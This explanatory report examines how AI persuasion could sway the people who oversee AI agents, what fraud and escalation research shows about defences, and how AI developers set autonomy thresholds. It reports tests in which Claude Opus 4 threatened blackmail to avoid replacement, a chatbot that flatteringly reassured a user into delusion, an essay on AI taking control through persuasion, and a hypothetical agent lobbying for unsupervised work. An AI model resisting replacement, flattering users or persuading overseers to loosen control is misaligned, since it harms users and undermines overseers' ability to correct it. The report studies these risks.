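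Personalisation barely increased persuasion. The researchers tried giving the model each participant's views and the reasons for them, and training models on people's age, politics and other details. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an earlier study found a clear benefit from tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles, and that researchers define personalisation in different ways. Nobody has tested personalisation by an agent that has worked with the same scientist for months. Such an agent would have much more information about her than a survey records, for example that her contract ends in June and she needs a result before then.

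Of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, giving people lots of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting at its most persuasive would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims in a conversation of several minutes, and six or seven of them (nearly 30%) would be inaccurate,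 compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

False claims don't seem to be what makes a model persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, offers a likely explanation for why a persuasive model might make false claims anyway. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and start using worse ones.

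An AI can therefore mislead people without intending to lie, just by trying to make a strong case. If the research agent supports its request to work unsupervised at night with 20 specific figures, the scientist will probably find it more convincing than a request with three, even though she could check three in a morning and would need a week to check 20.

An AI can persuade people even when they know it is trying to. In a separate study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The AI still moved support by 2–3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising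 on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

The same researchers found effects of more than ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before, but probably far fewer had done so about psychedelics. Most overseers likewise haven't made up their minds about how much time an agent would save at night.

### Discoveries, farewells and pleas

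Experiments on AI persuasion last minutes or days and end with a debriefing, but ordinary use has no set length and no debriefing. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical uses, and that it threatened the encryption the internet depends on. He wrote to warn government agencies. In August, The New York Times reported that he had asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times and that it had reassured him every time. He began to doubt it after he described his ideas to another company's chatbot, which replied that they were almost certainly worthless.

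Brooks's case has the main parts of the process overseers should worry about. An AI promised a huge benefit, he spent more and more on it, and he acted on its advice. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot had no plan. It had learned to be agreeable, and its agreement made him more excited. Asking it to check itself didn't help, because its answers came from the same conversation that had produced his belief. A claim like his is also harder to dismiss at a glance now that AI has helped make real mathematical breakthroughs.

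Such cases can't show how common the problem is, but they show that the effect on some people can be very different from the average. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moves by ten points, or that one person in ten moves by a hundred and the rest don't move.

People can also act on an AI's behalf without any argument from it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some describing the old model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Some protesters had practical reasons, such as work they had built around GPT-4o, but OpenAI reversed its original decision partly because people had grown attached to the model. The reversal restored users' access to GPT-4o without giving it more freedom to act.

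Models sometimes plead for themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that another model would replace it. It usually favoured ethical responses when it had a range of options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, but it often threatened to expose an engineer's affair when its only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. The testers had designed the scenario to be extreme, and no real person received its pleas or threats.

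In early 2026, Anthropic also granted a request from Claude Opus 3, a retired model that had said in an interview that it would like to keep sharing its reflections. The company gave it a newsletter, and staff review what it writes before publication. Anthropic was trying to respect the model's preferences, and the model had not promised anything in return.

None of these experiments or cases documents an AI lobbying a real overseer for wider permissions by promising benefits, or an overseer granting an AI more autonomy because of such promises. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A manager who lets an agent run overnight after reading its optimistic forecast would record the approval as a business decision, and might not remember that the agent wrote the forecast.

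### How persuasive an AI would have to be

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI slightly better than Lenin or Napoleon could take control of a country. They did it with ordinary human abilities, and the AI could do it through human allies, by backing many and dropping those who made no progress. This would take much less than the ability to talk anyone into anything, which people who worry about AI persuasion often imagine. The essay regards the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built. It takes cases like Brooks's as proof that current models can win people over.

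The essay began as a reply to a friend who thought that societies adapt because people notice strange events, grow suspicious and resist, whereas a security hole in a computer stays open until somebody fixes it. Readers added other objections. One argued that evolution has probably made humans good at persuasion, but not at mathematics, because persuading others has long helped them survive and reproduce. Another argued that cult leaders rely on drugs, group pressure and physical presence, and that an AI with only words may not be able to match them. A third thought an AI might not need to be clever, because a merely likeable one could bring together talented people who would then pursue power for it. The campaign for GPT-4o is a mild example of people organising around a model.

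The experiments give some support to the idea that AI persuasion has a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, going from 10 points to 20 would take roughly two million times as much. They also mention theories that there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, and doubt that many voters would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political conversations.

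AI models can also become more persuasive without more computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after initial training. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, a small open model rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched a version of GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced every model in these studies with more capable ones, so the figures may understate what AI can do now.

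The other limits protect voters better than they protect overseers. A voter can ignore a chatbot, but the scientist has to read the agent's reports as part of her job. Persuasion also has to last until election day to change a vote, but it only has to last until the scientist signs to get the agent more autonomy. Even if two-thirds of the effect has worn off a month later, the agent will already have worked unsupervised at night for that month.

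A small persuasive advantage also has a larger effect over many requests. In the earlier example, an overseer who approved 2% of unsound requests had a 64% chance of approving at least one of 50. If a persuasive agent multiplied the odds of each approval by 2.1, the figure for people changing sides on a policy, her approval rate would rise to about 4%, a change most organisations would never notice. Her chance of approving at least one of the 50 would rise to 88%.

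That calculation assumes she treats each request separately, an assumption the quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt. If she catches the agent in a bad argument, she may trust the next one less. She may also ask a colleague. But she has to recognise the bad argument to become suspicious, and the colleague needs time and a reason to disagree.

The evidence therefore supports the essay's main point better than its more dramatic examples. Today's AI changes most people's views only modestly, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it could take over a country by talking. Even limited persuasion could still sway an approval decision, because the agent needs a yes from only one person who was already half inclined to give it. Pushback is the best reason for optimism, but someone has to provide it. The other candidate's supporters can use a chatbot too in an election, but in the laboratory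 the agent, its vendor and the project lead may all have reasons to push for unsupervised nights, and often nobody has the job of arguing to keep the human sign-off.

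## What has been shown to prevent fraud and escalation

When nobody is assigned to argue against a request, the easiest substitute is to warn the decision-maker. Other defences take part of the decision away from the decision-maker by delaying it, giving it to someone else or fixing it in advance.

### Warnings and training

Because victims of investment fraud were worse than other people at spotting the lines fraudsters use, Shadel and Pak suggested teaching investors "persuasion literacy" as well as finance. A survey of victims can't show that such lessons would have protected them. To test that, researchers have to teach some people and not others, then compare the two groups.

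In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested a short lesson on fraud tactics with 1,976 American adults. They randomly assigned people to watch the lesson as a three-minute video, read the same material, or get no lesson. The lesson covered five tactics: promises of huge returns, sellers posing as experts, claims that others have already bought, urgency, and free gifts that make people feel obliged. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to invest in several offers, some fraudulent and some legitimate. Three months later, half of the trained group saw the other version of the lesson as a reminder.

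| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | Text | Video | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight after | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Legitimate offer, straight after | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | – |
| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lesson worked very well at first, and mostly put people off the frauds. Six months later, people who had seen it only once did no better than people who had never seen it. The reminder preserved only about a quarter of the original effect. Even then, every group preferred the fraudulent offers to the legitimate ones.

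The reminder helped people with more financial knowledge and higher cognitive test scores, but had no detectable effect on the bottom third. This is encouraging for expert overseers, although the participants were rating imaginary investments, with no fraudster there to answer their doubts.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes two other experiments that came closer to real fraud by telephoning people and later trying to deceive them. In 2003 the AARP Foundation reached 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call sheets. Those it warned were less susceptible to a fraudulent pitch within the next five days. Scheibe and colleagues called 895 past victims and tried a mock fraud on them two or four weeks later. Warnings about the same fraud and about a different one both helped, but the former seemed to wear off sooner.

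The effects of practice may last longer than those of written advice. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* reports that people who practiced sorting real emails and websites from fake ones, with immediate feedback, were still better at it two to three weeks later, when written tips had stopped working. In a Kenyan experiment, tips about fraudulent text messages also led people to reject genuine ones, so an overseer who trains people to be suspicious should check whether they start refusing legitimate requests too.

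Mass warnings have done much worse. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent an online message to clients over 40, telling them not to give log-in details to callers. Jensen and his colleagues compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other clients, using the age limit and the date of the message to estimate its effect. They found no significant effect in any of their models, even though 149 of the 247 frauds were phone calls to obtain log-in details, which the message warned about. A sample this small could miss a modest benefit, and many clients may never have opened the message. One of the bank's fraud experts also thought it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

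Warnings seem to work best when they appear on the payment screen and refer to that particular payment. But scammers coach victims to get past their bank's warnings. In interviews with 20 British victims that the consumer organisation Which? commissioned in 2022, this was one of the two main ways scammers secured a payment, along with urgency. A victim who already has an explanation for the warning may even trust the scammer more when it appears.

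### Delaying a payment

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the fraudster persuades the victim to make the bank transfer. Until late 2024, a British bank that suspected a scam could warn its customer but generally had to make the payment, as Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. Now it can hold the payment for up to three more business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else who could help. The law permits such delays but doesn't require them, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024).

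Delaying a payment removes the urgency and gives other people time to check it. It is also much easier than getting the money back. British banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

The drawback is false alarms. The Treasury expected between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments to raise an alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total. Frontier Economics counted about 35,000 scam payments a month, or 420,000 a year. If the Treasury's forecast covers a year, and every scam payment raised an alert, only 3–16% of alerts would be for real scams. The rest would be for legitimate payments, such as those to builders, solicitors or staff.

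Nobody knows how well this has worked. Before the law took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's cost estimates, rated the plan for monitoring it as weak (*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). Two years later, banks gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how many payments they had held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried that holding payments could stop companies from paying their staff.

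A hold also achieves little if the customer is just as convinced when it ends. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* describes an 82-year-old retired engineer whose online girlfriend told him they would inherit $15 million if they married. He sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks. His bank's president and an FBI agent tried to tell him it was a scam, but he still set off to drive 1,000 miles to meet her and stopped only because he had a car accident.

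American brokers can bring in someone the fraudster hasn't persuaded. Since 2018 they have had to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account, and they may hold withdrawals by customers aged 65 or over if they suspect exploitation. Many states have similar laws. The economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that suspected exploitation of older people fell by about 4–6%. They measured this using financial firms' reports of suspicious activity, which depend on how willing firms are to report. The laws also combine holds with legal protection for staff who report, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of calling a trusted contact.

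In Australia, the securities regulator found in 2023 that the four largest banks were stopping only about 13% of scam payments by value. The government also helped take down thousands of fake investment websites that year to keep their offers from reaching people. Reported losses from investment fraud fell 29% in the second half of 2023, but there was no comparison group, so other causes may explain some of the fall.

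### Making banks pay for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to stop fraud, and neither has the victim's emotional attachment to the scammer. The receiving bank can also look for accounts that criminals use to collect money, which victims have no way to detect.

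In the first year, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. One firm told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had led a review of its fraud controls because of the new costs. The five banks with the highest rates of money sent to fraudsters, relative to their customers' payments, cut those rates by 43–88%. Among the five banks with the lowest rates, changes ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

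Frontier Economics takes this pattern as a sign that the rule worked, because the worst banks had the most to gain. But unusually bad figures tend to improve even without a new rule. The rule also applied to every bank at once, so there is no comparison group, and many slow investment scams from that year have not yet been discovered.

Some fraud seems to have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. An estimate that counts only the measured fall in fraud and the banks' extra costs puts the rule's net benefit at £17–29 million a year. An estimate that also includes likely savings from slow scams and attributes the whole international increase to the rule ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million a year. The true effect could be better, since fraud might have grown without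 the rule.

So far, there is little sign that refunds from banks have made customers careless, as some people expected. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to Payment Systems Regulator figures to March 2026 (PSR, 2026). But only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy in January 2025, and it could not have made the rest less careful.

### Controls inside institutions

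Institutions often add controls after a scandal, but seldom measure what the controls prevent.

Dual control requires two people to complete a transaction, so a deceiver has to persuade both. Suppose each person approves 10% of bad requests. If they judge independently, both will approve only 1%. If the second person copies the first person's decision 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, both will approve 8.2%, so the second approval adds very little protection. This can easily happen, as it did at Heartland, where staff approved their own boss's wires.

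A related control is to have different people make deals and record them. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after its Singapore trader Nick Leeson hid losses of more than £800 million. He was in charge of both jobs, although internal auditors had recommended separating them the year before.

Dual control, which requires two people to approve a decision, is popular, but experiments give reason to doubt that it prevents corruption. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora let either one person or a pair decide whether to take bribes, and the pairs were more corrupt. Both members of a pair profited, so the experiment tests how people act when they share a temptation, not whether two people are harder to fool than one. The result is still a good reason to choose a second approver who gains nothing from approving.

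Approval tiers send larger decisions to more senior staff, who then don't have to check everything. But people can avoid senior review by keeping a request just below the threshold or splitting it up. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that when Czech officials gained more freedom to choose bidders for contracts below certain values, contracts bunched just under those values, and more of them went to firms with anonymous owners. A limit on the running total would be harder to evade than a limit on each request.

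Approvals can also cost more than they save. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera and colleagues report an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that gave some government purchasing officers more freedom from the officials who approved their spending. Those officers paid 9% less for goods of the same quality, and the savings were larger where approvers had tended to delay requests. Ordinary purchases like these can do only limited harm, so the result doesn't justify removing approvals from decisions that could ruin an institution.

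Under independent custody, an outside firm holds the assets, so the person reporting them can't invent them. Madoff's own firm supposedly held his clients' shares. In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule, and many advisers with access to clients' money now need a yearly surprise examination by an independent accountant. The Government Accountability Office reviewed the rule in 2013 and estimated what advisers paid for these examinations, but not how much fraud they prevented.

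Independent custody protects clients only if the examiner checks the holdings directly with the custodian. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor had reportedly relied for years on documents from a trustee instead of confirming the balances with the bank.

Audits have the best evidence of any control here, although the largest experiments concern officials who steal rather than people who have been deceived. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covers more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. The villages knew about the audits in advance, so the threat was enough to reduce the losses. In Brazil, where a lottery selected towns for audit, Avis,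 Ferraz and Finan (2018) estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

Whistleblowers help because they often know what is happening and have not been deceived. The 2002 Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. The protection proved weak. Richard Moberly found that in the first three years, employees who complained of retaliation won only 3.6% of the initial government investigations.

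Paying whistleblowers seems to work better. After Madoff's fraud, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 offered whistleblowers 10–30% of large penalties. Berger and Lee (2022) estimated that this reduced accounting fraud by 12–22% at the firms it affected most. Someone still has to investigate the reports properly, which the SEC failed to do with Madoff.

### Experiments on reducing escalation

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways to stop people from putting more into a failing choice. Business students picked one of two beers for extra marketing money, learned that it had sold badly, and then divided a further budget between the two. Three measures reduced the share that went to the failing beer:

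- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the beer missed them
- telling people that others would judge how they made the decision, not how it turned out
- making a bad result less threatening to the person who had chosen

All of this was hypothetical. Replications of Staw's original experiment have also had mixed results, so these remedies may address a smaller problem than he and Simonson thought.

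Limits set in advance work because people choose them before they have a decision to defend. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that managers stuck with a losing product even when they had better information about it. Setting a stopping rule beforehand helped, as did bringing in a new decision-maker.

People often break limits they are free to move. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa, Imas and Weber) found that people in experiments and ordinary traders planned to stop after losses but then kept going. Limits can also stop projects that are worth continuing. Chip Heath (1995) found that people who had used up a mental budget sometimes refused to spend more even when the next step was worth its cost. A limit on total spending is therefore riskier than one based on results, such as a rule to stop after a missed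 forecast.

How much people invest can also depend on what happens by default. In Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979), people investing in the hope of winning a jackpot put in more when the investment continued until they stopped it than when they had to choose to continue.

Someone who takes over a decision has no earlier choice of their own to defend. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that they recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. This finding probably overstates the benefit of a new decision-maker, because new managers also like to blame their predecessors, and bad loans may have driven the old managers out. Sunk costs can also sway people who had no part in the original decision, including successors.

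The prospect of losing control can make people hide bad news. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank where a worse risk rating brought a borrower closer monitoring or a different loan officer, and found that officers avoided giving ratings that would trigger these changes. Reviews therefore have to happen on fixed dates or be called by someone other than the person who could lose control.

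Judging people on their methods reduces their need to prove that an earlier choice was right. A manager can admit that a careful decision turned out badly, but she can follow every step and still be wrong. In a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that people judged on their results forecast more accurately than people judged on their methods. Those judged on their methods shared more useful knowledge, and judging both combined some of the advantages. Methods may be the better test for a single decision, where luck matters a lot, while results may be better for a long series of forecasts.

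### Which defences depend on the person being persuaded

A defence is much more useful if it still works when the person being persuaded is completely convinced. The table ranks the defences by how well researchers have measured their effects, not by how well they work. Independent custody ranks low because nobody has measured what it prevents, yet Madoff could hardly have run the same fraud if an outside firm had held the shares and reported them directly to his clients.

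| Rank | Defence | Evidence | Does it work on someone fully convinced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits | Large field experiments, mostly on theft | Yes, if auditors get records from elsewhere |
| 2 | Lessons with reminders | Large randomised trial with imaginary offers | No |
| 3 | Rewards for whistleblowers | Comparison of firms before and after a law | Yes, if someone acts on the report |
| 4 | Bank liability | National figures before and after, with some displacement | Yes, if the bank refuses the payment |
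| 5 | A new decision-maker | Experiments and bank records | Yes, unless past spending sways the newcomer |
| 6 | Limits set in advance | Mostly laboratory experiments | Only if that person can't move them |
| 7 | Judging process instead of outcome | Laboratory experiments, with mixed later results | No |
| 8 | Holds and trusted contacts | One estimate from American state laws, almost no British data | Only if someone else can refuse |
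| 9 | Dual control, approval tiers and independent custody | Mostly case studies and logic | Yes, if the second party is independent |
| 10 | Mass warnings | No significant effect at a Danish bank | No |

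## How developers and governments now decide on AI autonomy

Companies that build advanced AI also use it to develop their next models, so they face the same decision the laboratory faced about its research agent, but on a far larger scale. They have written rules for some of these decisions. Governments have added rules of their own, mostly about which models a company may release.

### How much of the work AI already leads

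Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On that scale, an AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

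*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic reached the figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. Claude therefore helped measure its own role, and the two models could share a blind spot. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and a constant bias couldn't explain such a steep rise.

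Nobody could approve all of this work step by step. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 45 an hour for each agent. An automated system checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the system often misses them.

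Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This doesn't show that Google's AI has less autonomy than Anthropic's, because Google counted code changes while Anthropic graded research tasks. A change that a person steered at Google might count as AI-led work at Anthropic.

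Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both could be true if AI speeds up many steps but the slowest ones still limit the overall pace. The company also has reasons to downplay AI's contribution in a safety report and emphasize it in an interview.

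Better measurements would help developers and governments decide how much autonomy to give AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from tests of what AI can do, which may not reflect how companies use it. They also propose tracking whether oversight keeps up with automation. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk staff have.

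### Anthropic's promise to pause

By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks describing how they would test their models and limit the risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

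Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which was too little to prove a high risk but enough to rule out a strong claim of low risk. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models had arrived before it finished.
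- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now put more emphasis on competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" as a reason for the change in a statement quoted by Firstpost. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

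This argument depends on how much would be lost by refusing, the *R* in the earlier calculation, and that amount needs evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", though it considers that situation likely. It gave up a firm commitment partly because of a forecast about its competitors, and each competitor could use the same forecast to justify going ahead.

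Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic clarified in April that it also remains free to pause at any time, but overseers outside the company can't rely on that freedom as they could have relied on a promise to pause.

Many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI laboratory are worthless. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but this would have undermined their purpose. Doing so would probably have been worse, because outsiders would have had more trouble noticing the change.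 Even so, Anthropic was able to change its own limits, and the experiments on escalation suggest that limits set in advance work best when the people they bind can't change them.

On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. Signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers disagree on whether AI development should slow down or speed up, so they may agree on little beyond the charge of inconsistency. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

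The charge is serious, but a company can want a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. Staff at several laboratories seem to agree. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter, reports that about 1,337 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. However, a company looking for an excuse to continue could also say that it would pause only if others did. How a company acted once its competitors agreed to a verifiable pause would be much better evidence of its sincerity.

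### A threshold that is hard to pin down

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is the rule closest to the laboratory's problem. In early February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with one that applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

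Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the distinction matters. Capabilities depend on the computing power used for training as well as on the methods researchers improve, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone would require those methods to improve perhaps two to three times faster.

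Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so

speed of improvement ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the speed of research requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. These figures are very uncertain, but a threshold based on researcher productivity would apply once AI doubled it, while Anthropic's might not apply until AI had multiplied it by about ten.

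Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is disputed. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it didn't yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

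METR then investigated from inside Anthropic. It published its result on November 5, which AP (2026) summarised as AI development moving at around twice the pace of a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says METR found that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. She believes Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while the company wrote in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

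They could disagree partly because the baselines differ. The July 2026 version of the policy uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared the past twelve months with the twelve before. If AI was already helping in that earlier year, the speed-up over purely human research is larger than METR's figure. If progress had been faster at some point before then, doubling the previous year's pace might not be enough under the policy.

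Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to report that redactions had occurred. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and news reports and commentary based on its assessment don't count as further checks.

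In the February version, crossing the threshold brings closer logging of AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. It does not require Anthropic to stop. The company decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so its judgement also affects when outside review becomes compulsory.

Under a change made in April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Employees can also report possible violations of the policy or ask about them informally. Trust members and employees can question a decision, but the changes don't give them a general power to stop a model from receiving more autonomy.

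### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and tests of persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

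In September 2026, OpenAI said it would start publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, beginning with six. These reports could help outsiders see failures that a company plays down in its own risk assessment, although OpenAI still chooses what to publish.

Google DeepMind sets separate critical levels for AI that accelerates AI research and AI that automates it. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google says the two would probably appear together, but either alone could increase some risks. One danger it considers is that progress could outpace human oversight. Under its framework, Google's internal councils review the company's response when a model approaches a critical level.

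Of the three companies, Google DeepMind tests most directly for manipulation. Its Gemini 4 Argon report includes a harmful-manipulation assessment with a section on outside testing. But Google places the assessment under misuse, so it mainly concerns people who use a model to influence others. In the laboratory's case, the agent itself may be persuading the person who supervises it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion either, but it recommends that developers of highly trusted systems show that their models aren't inclined to deceive or manipulate users. It also warns that an AI that does much of the research behind a risk assessment might manipulate the evidence. That warning comes closest to an overseer's situation, but it is a recommendation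 for the industry.

The laboratory would learn fairly little from a good score on manipulation tests like those of Akbulut and colleagues, because a manager who reads an agent's reports for six months has different knowledge, incentives and habits from the participants in those tests. A direct test of the risk would measure whether managers approve more unsound requests when an AI writes them, and none of the three frameworks requires such a test before an AI is given more autonomy.

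### Rules in Europe and the United States

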